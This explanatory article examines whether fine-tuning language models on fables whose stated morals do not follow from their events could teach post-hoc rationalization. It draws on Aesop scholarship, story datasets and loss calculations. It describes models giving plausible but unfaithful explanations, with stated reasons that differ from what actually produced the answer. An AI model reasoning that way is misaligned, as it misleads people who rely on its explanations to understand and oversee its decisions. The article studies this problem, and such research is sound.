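# Training language models on stories whose stated lesson does not follow from the events

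## What does it mean for a story's lesson to follow from its events?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots run on such models. After the initial training, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts chosen for a purpose, such as sample conversations, medical questions with answers, or short stories. Each text slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make similar text more likely, so fine-tuning can change a model's behavior as well as its knowledge.

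Stories in such a training set often end as fables do, with a sentence that states the lesson. Sometimes the events don't support the lesson, and the model trains on a text that presents it as if it followed from them. Whether this does any harm depends on how models learn to give reasons.

A rationale is text that gives the reasons for an answer or conclusion. If a model labels a news claim false and adds two sentences explaining why, those sentences are the rationale. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats free-text rationales as one of three common forms of explanation. Another form highlights the input words that most influenced the model's prediction.

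The remaining form is chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. A model working out a train's arrival time may first write the departure time, then the length of the journey, then the sum. Because the model's earlier words become part of its input, the written steps can shape the answer, though they don't have to.

### A farmer, a dam and four lessons

For example, a very short fable might describe a farmer who neglects a cracking dam above the fields all winter. In spring the river floods, but the water happens to run down the other side of the valley and never touches the dam. In autumn the farmer brings in a good harvest.

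Suppose the story ends with "prudence pays". A writer who ends a story with a lesson offers the story as a reason to believe it, but these events are a reason to doubt it, because the only person in the story was imprudent and did well. The events contradict the lesson in this sense, though not logically. Prudence might still be the better choice on most farms in most years, and the farmer might have slept better behind a sound dam.

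"Be kind to strangers" fails more simply, because the story has no strangers and nobody in it is kind. "The careless always prosper" has the right subject and direction, but it is far too general to follow from one farmer's accidental escape in one spring. "Luck can spare the careless" fits because it attributes the escape to luck, since where the water went made the difference, and because it is only a claim that such a thing can happen.

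Researchers have created some of these mismatches as wrong answers for reading tests. Guan, Liu and Huang (2022), in *A Corpus for Understanding and Generating Moral Stories*, collected 4,209 Chinese and 1,779 English stories, each with its moral. In one of their tests, the wrong morals come from stories on other topics, so they are irrelevant in the way that "be kind to strangers" is. In another, the researchers replace one word with its opposite, so that "unity is strength" becomes "unity is weakness" and the story contradicts it. Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025), in *MORABLES*, a test built on 709 fables, created irrelevant morals by having a language model write them from the characters' traits without access to the plot.

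### Why logical entailment is the wrong standard

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. That standard is far too strict for a story and its lesson. In one of the stories that Guan and colleagues collected, four cows graze together, so no lion or tiger can kill them. They quarrel and go off in different directions, and a tiger and a lion kill them one by one. The moral is "unity is strength". Few readers would dispute it, but the story does not entail it. One case cannot prove a general rule, and an invented case is weaker still, because the author decided how it would come out. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesop's Fables*, Aristotle recommended fables to public speakers partly because they are easier to invent than real parallels are to find, but that also makes them poor proof.

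Entailment is also sometimes too weak a test, because a story can entail statements that aren't lessons. For example, the dam story entails that at least one farmer in it had a dam.

The encyclopedia article describes fables as arguments by analogy. A speaker tells the assembly a story, and the listeners have to compare it with their own situation, judge how alike the two are and decide what to do. This suggests a better standard. A *supported lesson* is a stated lesson that a reader could reasonably draw from the story's events alone. An *unsupported lesson* is one that the events contradict, are irrelevant to, or are too weak to justify, whether or not the lesson is true. The word "alone" matters because readers already know a good deal about dams, which makes it easy to accept "prudence pays" without checking whether the events support it.

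"Unity is strength" follows from its story and "the careless always prosper" does not, although both generalize from a single case. The cows' story shows the same animals together and apart, so the reader can see how separation led to their deaths. In the dam story, the farmer's neglect contributed nothing to the harvest. If the flood had taken the near side of the valley, the same neglect would have ruined the farmer. Even without "always", the lesson would not follow, because "carelessness pays" still attributes to carelessness a result that was due to luck.

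"Reasonably" leaves room for disagreement. Marcuzzo and colleagues screened five graduate-level native English speakers by asking them to pick the best of five morals for each of twenty fables, some deliberately ambiguous. Their agreement was between 0.6 and 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also had to replace at least one answer option, right or wrong, for 152 of the 709 fables in the full collection. Those replacements included wrong options that fitted too well and morals with outdated values, so the figure doesn't measure how many morals failed to fit. Still, the results suggest that readers mostly agree about fit, though a minority of stories remains open to argument.

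### Unsupported lessons and false ones

Suppose the dam fable ended with "honesty is the best policy". That may be true, but the story gives no reason to believe it, because nobody in it lies or tells the truth.

A lesson can also follow from a story's events without being a good one. In an old Greek fable, a wolf catches a thin dog asleep in front of a barn. The dog begs the wolf to wait until a wedding feast has fattened it up, and when the wolf comes back, the dog is sleeping on the roof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the lesson to be that you should promise an enemy anything while the enemy has the upper hand, then break the promise afterwards. The events support that lesson fairly well, though it may not be one to teach children. Guan and colleagues make the same distinction in their collection, where a moral has to align with its story but need not reflect virtuous behaviour.

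An editor who checks only whether the last line of each training story is good advice could approve a thousand stories without noticing that none of their lessons follows from the events.

### How Aesop's fables got their morals

The problem is much older than computers. The fables attributed to Aesop survive in collections, and the morals in those collections have a complicated history of their own.

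Scholars call a moral after the story an epimythium and a heading before it a promythium. Justin David Strong's *How to Interpret Parables in Light of the Fable* traces how the two became confused. In a speech or longer narrative, the epimythium applied the fable to the matter at hand. The promythium probably began as an index entry. Orators kept stocks of fables, and a heading such as "against those who treat strangers well but friends badly" helped them find a suitable one quickly. Later collectors forgot the difference. The classicist B. E. Perry conjectured that at least 36 of the closing morals in the Collectio Augustana, the earliest Greek prose collection, began as headings of this kind, since they are still worded that way. If Perry was right, some morals began as notes on when a story might be useful, which is a looser relation than following from its events.

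Scholars disagree about how much the later collectors added. Perry thought that epimythia entered the collections only in the last centuries BCE, while others think they had been there as long as the headings. Scholars even disagree about whether the oldest surviving Greek fable, about a hawk and a nightingale in a poem by Hesiod from around 700 BCE, has a stated moral. Strong lists it as having an epimythium, but Mann (2015), in *The Fabulist in the Fable Book*, finds no explicit moral there and describes a long argument over whose side the reader should take. The translator Robin Waterfield suggests in *Simple Yet Profound* that one of the characters spoke the lesson in the earliest fables.

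People clearly treated the moral as a detachable part. *The Puzzle in Babrius's Prologue* (2018) records that adding various morals to a given fable was an ancient school exercise. In one fable, a wolf promises a heron a fee for pulling a bone from his throat, then declares that getting its head safely out of his jaws is payment enough. The moral is different in nearly every ancient source. One is that helping scoundrels brings no return. In a Jewish commentary, the moral is that the people should be content to have dealt with a foreign power and come out in peace. A reader could draw either moral from the events.

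Other morals fit their stories badly. In the Roman poet Phaedrus's version of the fox and the crow, the fox flatters the crow into singing, which makes it drop its food. One manuscript ends the fable with a two-line moral. The first line, on the power of cleverness, suits the story, but the second ranks intelligence above *virtus*, roughly courage or manly worth, and Mann points out that the crow has no notable *virtus*. Perry suspected that the moral came from another fable. In *Mesebeszéd*, a study of an eleventh-century Byzantine translation of 62 Syriac fables, Farkas reports that several of the closing morals differ from the Syriac and are often hard to connect with what the fables teach.

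Nobody seems to have counted how many morals across the whole tradition don't fit their fables. The boldest estimate comes from the poet Anthony Madrid, who judges in an essay for *The Paris Review* that roughly half of the Greek morals are either so obvious as to be pointless or read as if the writer had never seen the fable. This is one reader's impression, and it combines two opposite faults, since an obvious moral is supported by its story. Spielhofer, in *Of Lions and Eunuchs*, likewise finds most of the epimythia (closing morals) superfluous in Babrius, who put Aesop's fables into Greek verse. If anything, this suggests that they fit. In Madrid's example of a poorly fitting moral, Zeus asks the tortoise why she missed his wedding feast, she replies that there is no place like home, and he condemns her to carry her house on her back. The moral, that many people prefer a simple life at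 home to rich meals at other people's tables, reflects the tortoise's remark but not her punishment.

Madrid goes further and suggests that readers may bring every moral to a story from outside, since the tale of the grasshopper and the ants can serve as a warning against idleness or as a complaint about how the comfortable treat the hungry. If so, no lesson would fit any story better than another. But the example shows only that one story can support more than one lesson. Mann also stresses how many readings a fable allows, but holds that its setting limits which ones are plausible. The dam story supports "luck can spare the careless" and "a good harvest is no proof of good farming" equally well, but no reading of it supports "be kind to strangers".

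### Faithful, plausible and valid explanations

To judge a fable's lesson, a reader only has to check whether it fits the story. A model's explanation of its own answer is harder to judge, because the reader also wants to know whether the stated reasons produced the answer.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an explanation *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its answer. Newer work, including Sun's thesis and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), uses similar definitions. The 2020 paper also gives a simple example of how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Engineers build a model that makes decisions, then add a component that explains each decision and train it on sample explanations. The component learns to produce text that people find convincing,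 but nothing guarantees that the text matches how the decision was made. The paper argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who relies on a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend.

An argument is logically valid if its conclusion follows from its reasons, regardless of who reached the conclusion or how. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Camburu's warning that a correct argument for the right answer is not necessarily a faithful account of the model's decision, since the model may have reached the same answer another way.

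Suppose someone asks a model whether the farmer with the cracked dam managed the land well. The model answers no and explains that good managers never stake a whole crop on the weather, and that this farmer did. The argument is valid, and most people would find it plausible. But if the model answers no whenever a question contains the word "neglects", even when the neglect has nothing to do with the land, its explanation is unfaithful. A faithful explanation would cite that word, even though the word's presence is a bad reason to conclude that the farmer managed the land poorly.

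*Post-hoc rationalization* means giving reasons for a conclusion as if they had led to it, when one had already settled on it for other reasons. Whether an explanation is a rationalization does not depend on whether it was written before or after the conclusion. A judge who writes an opinion the day after making up her mind is not rationalizing if she gives the considerations that moved her. A model's chain of thought comes before its answer but can still be a rationalization, if the model would have given the same answer whatever the steps were. This is hard to detect. According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), researchers had no agreed measure of faithfulness. They either looked for counterexamples that disprove it in particular cases or measured the amount of post-hoc reasoning as a proxy for unfaithfulness.

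A story with an unsupported lesson resembles a rationalization. If the dam fable ends with "prudence pays", the lesson came from something other than the flood, perhaps from the tendency of a person or a story-writing model to finish on good advice. A careful reader can spot the gap between the events and the lesson because both are on the page. A model's explanation, however, can support its answer perfectly and still be unfaithful to whatever produced that answer, and the text may not reveal this.

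The central question is whether fine-tuning on stories with unsupported lessons teaches a model to justify conclusions that it reached on other grounds. Apparently nobody has tested this directly. A direct test would fine-tune two copies of a model on the same events and lessons, correctly paired for one copy and shuffled for the other, and then compare how faithfully the copies explain their answers to questions unrelated to fables. Published experiments have tested related questions, for example with training data whose reasoning does not match its answers, but none seems to vary whether a story's lesson fits its events.

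## How do unsupported lessons get into training stories?

A storyteller can start with events and look for a lesson in them, or start with a lesson and invent events to suit it. Either way, the storyteller can adjust one to fit the other. Someone who needs a very large number of stories has a language model write them, and has good reason to choose the lesson first. For example, a developer who wants stories that teach a model good conduct has to specify which conduct.

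Choosing the lesson first does no harm if the writer then builds a plot that supports it. But sometimes the developer has also chosen parts of the plot without considering the lesson, and sometimes the writer loses track of the lesson while writing. In other cases, the story comes first, and a person or a model adds a lesson afterwards.

### Plots and morals from separate lists

In *TF1-EN-3M*, Nadăș, Dioșan and colleagues (2026) describe generating three million English fables for about $405 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model small enough to run on consumer hardware. They suggest fine-tuning other small models on the fables.

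Each fable began as a prompt with six slots: a character, a trait, a setting, a challenge, an outcome and a moral. The researchers wrote a hundred options for each slot by hand. A program then picked one option per slot at random, so the model chose neither the outcome nor the moral. It had to combine all six into a story of around 250 words for children aged four to seven.

A hundred options in each of six slots allow a trillion different prompts. The challenge, outcome and moral can combine in a million ways, so among three million prompts each combination comes up about three times on average, whether or not it makes sense. The program also discarded duplicate prompts, used every option about equally often, and thinned out any pairing of challenge and moral that had become too common. This thinning depended only on frequency, not on whether the moral suited the challenge. If anything,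 it made the morals fit less well, since some pairings would be much more common than others among fables whose morals suited their plots.

For instance, some of the paper's sample options combine into an outline in which a greedy fox in a dense forest loses its food to a trick and learns to share. The moral could be "Don't cry wolf unless you mean it", although nothing in the outline involves a false alarm.

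A good writer could still make the moral follow from the events of this fable, because the outline leaves room for new ones. The fox might shout "thief" twice for fun and then find that no neighbour comes when a real trickster turns up, though the writer would also have to explain the sharing. A lazy writer would tell the story of the stolen food and have the narrator announce at the end that the fox had learned never to cry wolf. The researchers told the model to end with a clear connection to the moral, and a closing sentence that merely asserts the connection might seem to satisfy that instruction.

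Random selection therefore puts mismatches into the outlines, but we can't tell from this how many survive in the finished fables. Some morals are also so broad that they suit almost any plot in which the characters are nice to each other. The researchers knew that fit was a problem, and they cite Guan and colleagues' finding that models struggle to align events with morals as a reason for building specialised training data.

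### What the quality scores measured

Nadăș and colleagues scored some fables for "moral clarity", which they defined as how explicit and relevant the lesson was. Three language models rated each of these fables from 1 to 10 for moral clarity, grammar, creativity and adherence to the prompt.

Relevance is part of what makes a lesson supported, so a judge ought to mark down "be kind to strangers" at the end of the dam story. But "prudence pays" is explicit and relevant to a story about a careless farmer, even though the events contradict it. Checking adherence to the prompt is little better, because a fable that ends with the assigned moral has followed that part of the prompt regardless of what happened earlier.

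The researchers used the scores to choose among ten models, each of which wrote 100 fables. Only 100 of the 1,000 fables the judges read therefore came from the model that later wrote the three million. That model averaged 8.22 for moral clarity, the sixth-highest score, though all ten scores were close. The researchers chose it over two models with higher overall scores because its language suited young children.

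The judges barely agreed on individual fables, with agreement scores between 0 and 0.21, where 0 is chance. The paper attributes this to judges using the marks differently, as when one is stricter than another. But the correlations between their marks were also low, between 0.07 and 0.36, and a consistent difference in strictness would not lower them. The low agreement may be partly because most fables got similar marks. Averages over many fables do seem to separate better models from worse ones, since a commercial model used as a separate judge ranked the ten models in a similar order. The marks would still be a poor basis for deciding whether a particular fable belongs in a training set.

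The paper reports no step that compared each fable's moral with its plot or removed the fables in which the two disagreed. To check the finished collection, the researchers measured length and readability in a sample of 10,000 fables, compared 440 with one another to look for near-duplicates, and searched 5,000 for words such as "steal" and "fight". They read fables that the search had flagged and found that characters who steal or deceive always face consequences. This gives some reassurance about the outcomes, but a fable can punish a thief and still end with a moral about patience.

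Nadăș and colleagues also propose using the collection to test moral inference, in which a model reads a story and predicts the correct moral. The correct answer would presumably be the moral that the program picked for the prompt. If the plot doesn't support that moral, a model could be marked wrong for reading the story carefully.

### Lessons added afterwards

The collectors of old Greek fables added morals to stories that already existed. Language models also tend to explain the stories they write, including ordinary short fiction.

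*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) started with 10,272 published short stories. A language model reconstructed a writing prompt from each, and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each wrote a story from every prompt. The human and machine stories averaged nearly 5,000 words. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five models, then answered the same 304 questions about each story. Two human readers mostly agreed with its answers on a sample of 240.

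The narrator explicitly commented on the story's themes in 77% of the machine stories and 52% of the human ones. When a character grieves, for example, a machine story typically ends with the narrator stating what the character has learned. The machine stories were also more moralizing overall, scoring 3.94 on a five-point scale against 3.28 for the human stories.

None of this shows that the lessons are unsupported. Russell and colleagues measured how openly a story states its theme, but their main results include no question that compares the stated theme with the events. Some of their other findings suggest that the events may support the lessons. The machine stories had slightly tighter chains of cause and effect than the human stories, and the main character's own choices settled the outcome in 69% of them, compared with 46% of the human stories. Luck produced the harvest in the dam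 story, but if a farmer's decision determines the harvest, the events give some support to a lesson about that decision.

More stated lessons mean more chances to get one wrong. If the same share of narrators' comments failed to fit the events in machine and human stories, the machine stories would contain about 50% more ill-fitting comments than an equal number of human stories. But nobody knows whether the share is the same, and not every comment on a theme is a lesson.

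More direct evidence on added lessons comes from a 2022 study in which Guan and colleagues trained several models to read a story and write its moral. Three people judged whether each moral was faithful to the story. On 100 English stories, the model T5 produced 55 faithful morals, and a version that also received key words from the morals of similar stories produced 67. On 100 Chinese stories, the same two methods produced 31 and 36.

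In one of the English stories, a deer keeps frightening an owl until the owl says it has had enough, and the deer backs down. The human-written moral is that you shouldn't let anyone scare you all the time. The better model's attempts included "It's good to be scared", which the events contradict, and a warning against greed, which plays no part in the story.

These models were tiny by current standards, so the percentages don't indicate what a current model would do. The results do show that a moral can read well without fitting the story. The raters found 81 of the better model's English morals fluent and 67 faithful.

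### Writers who lose the thread

Guan and colleagues also ran the task in reverse. The models received a moral, the first sentence of a human story and an outline of up to eight short phrases, and had to write a story that conveyed the moral.

In one of the human-written stories, mice living in a grocery shop want warning of the new cat. A smart young mouse proposes tying a bell around the cat's neck, and everyone approves until an old mouse asks who will do it. The moral is "Empty solutions are of no worth." One machine-written version mentions "an empty solution" but ends with the mice happy, which if anything suggests that empty solutions work.

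The raters judged 57 of the better model's 100 English stories and 11 of its 100 Chinese stories faithful to the moral. Much of the failure was due to incoherence, since the raters found only about half of the English stories coherent, and an incoherent story can hardly support a lesson.

A stronger model's failures would probably be harder to notice because its stories are coherent. It might let the fox's story develop naturally, with the trick, the lost food and the sharing, and then end with the assigned moral because the prompt requires one. The fable would read well and contain everything the developer asked for.

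### Stories written to fit a norm

Starting from the lesson can work if the writer has enough freedom and clear rules. For *Moral Stories* (2020), Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues collected 12,000 short English narratives from 130 paid writers. Each writer saw a few norms at a time, such as "It's good to rescue an animal", and picked one to write about. Writers who couldn't think of a good story for any of them could say so and move on. The model that generated the three million fables did not have that option.

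In every narrative, a person has a goal and can pursue it by following the norm or by breaking it, and each choice has a consequence. For example, Jan wants a dog. Adopting one from the county shelter saves it from being put down, while buying one from a puppy mill contributes to the mistreatment of animals.

The instructions required each consequence to reflect whether the action followed the norm and to be much less likely without that action. The dam story would fail the second requirement, because the farmer would have brought in the same harvest with a sound dam. The paired actions also let a reader compare what happens with and without the good conduct, as the story of the four cows does.

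Emelin and colleagues reviewed samples of each writer's work, dismissed writers who kept submitting poor stories, and dropped about 2,000 of the roughly 14,000 narratives after a final check. They don't break down the reasons, so it is unclear how many of the 2,000 were dropped because their consequences didn't fit.

In the finished collection, good actions tend to turn out well and bad ones badly. A model given only an action, without the norm or the situation, classified it as good or bad with 79–84% accuracy. Adding the consequence raised accuracy to 98–99%, an increase the researchers attribute to this tendency. The most obvious mismatch, in which the wrongdoer prospers but the lesson recommends virtue, is therefore probably rare.

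Subtler unsupported lessons remain. One story uses a police interrogator and a terrorism suspect to illustrate the norm that "You shouldn't cause pain and discomfort to other people." When the interrogator treats the suspect with respect, the suspect refuses to speak. When the interrogator orders waterboarding, the suspect agrees to talk, but the interrogator can't tell whether the information is reliable. These events might support a lesson about torture as a source of information, but they offer little support for the norm, since neither consequence concerns the suspect's suffering.

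Guan and colleagues built their collection, STORAL, from texts on websites of moral tales. They hired annotators to separate each story from its moral, which was often hard because a character might state the moral in the middle of the plot. The moral had to align with the story and be general, with no mention of the characters. Annotators could tidy up either part, and could reject a text that needed a lot of creative rewriting.

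Even when a rule requires the moral to align with the story, the moral can claim more than the events support. In the paper's worked example, an astrologer walks along an open road gazing at the stars and falls into a muddy hole. The moral is to watch what is in front of you and "let the future take care of itself". The fall supports the first half but gives much weaker support to the second, because the astrologer fell from looking up while walking and could have studied the future safely while sitting down.

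### Has anyone counted?

Nobody appears to have measured how often the lessons in a training collection are unsupported. Guan and colleagues came closest when they tested their models, because their raters also judged the human originals. The raters accepted 88 of 100 human-written English morals and 86 of 100 Chinese ones as faithful to their stories. When they started from the moral and judged the human-written story instead, they accepted 93 English stories and 96 Chinese ones.

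The remainder is not a reliable estimate of how often lessons are unsupported in general. Annotators had already gone through this collection with instructions to keep morals and stories aligned, so its morals should fit their stories more often than those in an unchecked collection. The raters also saw each human text beside three machine-written ones, many of them poor, which may have made the human text look better than it was.

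The raters' verdicts don't quite measure support, either. They agreed that four of the English morals were unrelated to their stories and two conflicted with them, but that another three were not really morals. They had no specific label for a lesson that is too strong for its story, such as "the careless always prosper" for the dam story.

There isn't even a figure like this for machine-written fables, so any percentage for the three million would be a guess. But Nadăș and colleagues published every fable with the prompt that produced it, so a few careful readers could draw several hundred at random, compare each moral with the events, and count the morals that don't follow.

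## What could a model learn from a lesson that does not fit?

Suppose someone did that count and found that about one moral in seven didn't follow from its plot. The effect on a model fine-tuned on the fables would depend both on that proportion and on whether something else in each story, such as the kind of character, predicts the moral.

To predict the next word of a text, a language model gives every possible word a probability. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) uses the example of "The food was", after which a model might favor "delicious", "expensive" or "bland". Training then raises the probability of the word that actually came next. The model learns to predict the lesson at the end of a story in the same way, and nothing in this procedure checks whether the lesson follows from what came before it.

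### What the training loss rewards

Let p(M|E) be the probability that the model assigns to a story's lesson, M, after reading its events, E. Training minimizes the loss, which is −log p(M|E) averaged over the stories. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. The loss on a single story is 0 bits if the model gave the actual lesson a probability of 1, 1 bit if the probability was 1/2, and 2 bits if it was 1/4.

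Saunshi and colleagues define the loss the same way for single words, and the definition extends to whole lessons because the probability of a lesson is the product of the probabilities of its words. They also state the standard result that the average loss is lowest only when the model gives each word the probability with which it actually follows the text before it. The best predictor therefore reproduces the patterns in its training collection, good or bad.

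No real model fully reaches that point, as Saunshi and colleagues note, because data, training and the model itself are all limited. The calculations below are an argument about which way training pushes a model, and they don't show what any model has learned from stories.

A collection of stories might have four equally common lessons: "prudence pays", "luck can spare the careless", "honesty is the best policy" and "be kind to strangers". Each plot supports exactly one of them. If every story ends with the lesson that fits, a model can reduce its loss on the lessons to zero by predicting them from the events.

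Now let a program replace the lesson in 20% of the stories with one that it draws at random from the four. A quarter of those draws will pick the fitting lesson by luck, so the fitting lesson follows its events with probability 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.85. Each of the other three follows with probability 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. The lowest possible loss is −0.85 log 0.85 − 3 × 0.05 log 0.05, which also happens to come to about 0.85 bits. The same sum for other shares of random lessons gives these figures:

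| Stories with a random lesson | Best probability for the fitting lesson | Best probability for each other lesson | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 20% | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.85 bits |
| 50% | 0.625 | 0.125 | 1.55 bits |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.92 bits |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 bits |

When 20% of the lessons are random, a model that stayed 99% sure of the fitting lesson would have a loss of about 1.25 bits per story, so training lowers its confidence. A model that ignored the events would have a loss of 2 bits, so using them still helps. When 80% are random, the fitting lesson is still the best single guess, but using the events reduces the loss by only 0.08 bits. When all the lessons are random, the events don't help the model predict them.

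Statisticians call this kind of corruption label noise. Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models in *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, using a setup where the preceding text stays fixed but the next word is sometimes swapped for another. They observe that a model trained without correction learns to predict the noisy words. Their purpose was to adapt commercial models to tasks such as writing in a brand's style, but the same reasoning applies to a story whose events stay fixed while its lesson changes.

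An experiment supports the last row of the table. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned the model Llama 2 7B on four-option exam questions, some of them on topics unfamiliar to the model. On those, the wording of the question gave it little help in choosing an answer. The model's predictions on new unfamiliar questions approached the mix of answers to the unfamiliar training questions, which was an even split over A to D in one version and half B and half C in another. The researchers call this a "blind guess". On familiar questions, both versions still favored the right answer.

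Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on trivia. One model learned to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and another learned to answer that way to the same number of questions chosen regardless of familiarity. The first gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar, while the second gave it at about the same rate. If stories work the same way, unsupported lessons that cluster in confusing plots might teach a model to guess only when a plot is confusing. If those lessons were scattered across the whole collection, they would make the model less sure of every lesson.

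None of this is rationalization yet. In the 20% example, the model gives "be kind to strangers" a probability of 0.05 after the dam story. The mismatched lessons are drawn at random, so the model can't have learned to choose that one for some reason other than the story's events.

### When something other than the events decides

Suppose instead that the lesson in those 20% of stories depends on the main character. Stories about farmers end with "prudence pays", stories about foxes with "luck can spare the careless", stories about merchants with a lesson about honesty, and stories about travelers with one about kindness to strangers, whatever happens in the story. Every kind of plot features the four kinds of character equally often.

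An editor would find the same share of unsupported lessons as before, 15%. A model that uses only the events still cannot get its loss below 0.85 bits, but one that also uses the character can reduce it to about 0.54 bits. This model assigns probability 0.8 to the plot's lesson and 0.2 to the character's when the two differ, and it can assign probability 1 to the shared lesson when they agree. If the character determines the lesson in every story, the model can reach a loss of zero without learning anything from the events.

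Models do pick up cues of this kind. In one experiment, *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned the model Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 short stories about people who give advice. In half of the stories, a helpful adviser started talking about bees when someone said "don't", and in the other half, a dismissive adviser talked about crows instead. When a user later said "don't" in an ordinary chat, the model brought up the helpful character's topic in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The researchers swapped the topics in half of the runs, in case bees are easier to learn than crows. Instructing the model to be dismissive reversed the preference. The model had evidently learned both habits and which kind of character each belonged to.

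The cue can be much less obvious than a character. *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (2017) studied a reading test for which people wrote a right and a wrong ending to four-sentence stories. A simple classifier could tell the right endings from the wrong ones well above chance using only the style of the endings. People seem to write differently when they deliberately write a bad ending, and a model trained on their work could use that difference as a cue.

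So far the model has only learned to predict a lesson from the wrong thing. But stories rarely go straight from the last event to the lesson. The dam story might end with "The farmer looked at the full barn, thought of the cracked dam, and so he learned that prudence pays." If L is the text that leads up to the lesson and C is the character, the loss on the ending has two parts, −log p(L|E,C) for the link and −log p(M|E,C,L) for the lesson after it.

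To lower the first part, the model has to produce the kind of link the story's author wrote. The author knew which lesson was coming and chose details to suit it. A mention of the cracked dam is more likely before a lesson about prudence than before one about strangers, so a model that has inferred the lesson from the character will predict the link better. Training thus rewards the model for inferring the lesson from the character and then writing a link that gives a different reason for it. The honest link would be something like "he was a farmer, and stories about farmers end with prudence", but training makes that sentence less likely because no story contains it.

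Story training comes closest to post-hoc rationalization when the lesson rests on other grounds but the text presents the events as if they had led to it. Random lessons with linking passages are only partly similar. They would give the model practice in arguing from any plot to any moral, but the moral would be chosen at random.

The argument is weak where the link is a stock phrase, as many are. "And so he learned that" fits all four lessons equally well, so a model can predict it without first selecting a lesson, then use the character to predict the lesson when it reaches the blank. It would learn a cliché and a bad cue, but get no practice in making a case. Only links that cite particular events in support of a particular lesson push the model toward rationalization.

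### Lessons before and after the story

Greek collectors sometimes put a heading before a fable and sometimes a moral after it. A model that predicts from left to right learns to draw a lesson M from events E, or p(M|E), when the lesson comes last, and to write events for a given lesson, or p(E|M), when it comes first. If the lesson doesn't fit the story, the model learns to draw bad conclusions in the first case and to follow the given lesson only loosely in the second.

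For a perfect predictor, it wouldn't matter whether the lesson (M) came before or after the events (E), since p(E) × p(M|E) and p(M) × p(E|M) both equal the probability of the same story with the same lesson. Real models, however, often learn a relation in only one direction, which researchers call the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes it as a failure to answer an order-reversed question about a relation learned in the forward direction. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces the failure to the order of the training text and reports that training on both orders largely removes it. These results concern factual relations. If they extend to fables, a model could train on thousands of stories headed by badly matched lessons and still draw conclusions about as well as before.

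Order also affects how much the reasons matter. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, fine-tuned small models on commonsense questions with both an answer and a written rationale, then shuffled the words of the rationales. On one set of questions, shuffling barely changed GPT-2's accuracy when the rationale came after the answer (70.9% to 69.6%), but roughly halved it when the rationale came first (67.2% to 34.6%). A model's answer can depend only on the words before it, so a garbled link between the events and the lesson is more likely to spoil the lesson if the link comes first.

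The same fables can provide either exercise. Nadăș and colleagues published each of their three million fables with its prompt, which includes the moral. If a developer trains a model on the prompt and fable together, the model can copy the closing moral from the prompt, so it mostly has to learn how to write toward a known conclusion. Without the prompts, it has to work out each moral from the story.

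### Four possible outcomes

A model trained on stories with unsupported lessons might learn to ignore the events. It might only pick up the habit of moralizing, or it might absorb the lessons as values even though the stories gave no reason for them. It might also learn to rationalize, making up reasons why a lesson fits. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher could have the model finish a new fable, then change the events or the character and compare the endings.

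| Outcome | New events, same character | New character, same events | No story at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring events | Choice of lesson unaffected | Choice of lesson unaffected | Less use of material that the user supplies |
| Moralizing | A lesson appears, and may well fit | A lesson appears, and may well fit | Lessons turn up where nobody wanted one |
| Absorbing the lesson | Favorite lessons persist | Favorite lessons persist | Advice and choices lean toward those lessons |
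| Rationalizing | Same lesson, with new events as the reason | New lesson, with the same events as the reason | Stated reasons differ from what decided the answer |

These outcomes can occur together; for example, a model that moralizes more may also do it badly. But only a model that has learned to rationalize would be expected to change its reasons with the events while keeping the same conclusion.

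The derivation predicts that a model trained on random lessons will learn to ignore events, and several related experiments make this plausible. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned five sizes of Qwen3 on exam questions, with eight documents before each question. In some runs all eight came from the question's subject, and in others half or none did. The more relevant the documents were in training, the more the models relied on documents later. That helped when the documents supported the right answer and hurt when they were missing or misleading. A model that had learned to ignore events would therefore have a small advantage, because a misleading story would fool it less.

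Familiar lessons may make the problem worse. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites work by Goyal and colleagues showing that fine-tuning a model on answers it has already learned makes it rely more on memory and less on the text it is given. Any large model has seen "honesty is the best policy" many times in training, and can predict the end of the proverb from its beginning without using the plot.

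On the other hand, this kind of neglect can be shallow. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that most of the open models they tested got worse at finding a planted sentence in a long text after instruction fine-tuning. Much of the ability came back when the researchers removed the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. The models could still read the text, but had learned to give it less weight in the chat format. A model trained on stories with ill-fitting lessons might likewise ignore events only in texts that look like fables.

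Another test is to delete the decisive event. Majmudar and Filatova (2026) did this with language puzzles in *Load-Bearing Context*, removing the examples on which an answer depends. Models rarely declined to answer and were often still right, so they must have reached the answer some other way. If a model ends the dam story with the same lesson after the flood is removed, it was not basing that lesson on the flood.

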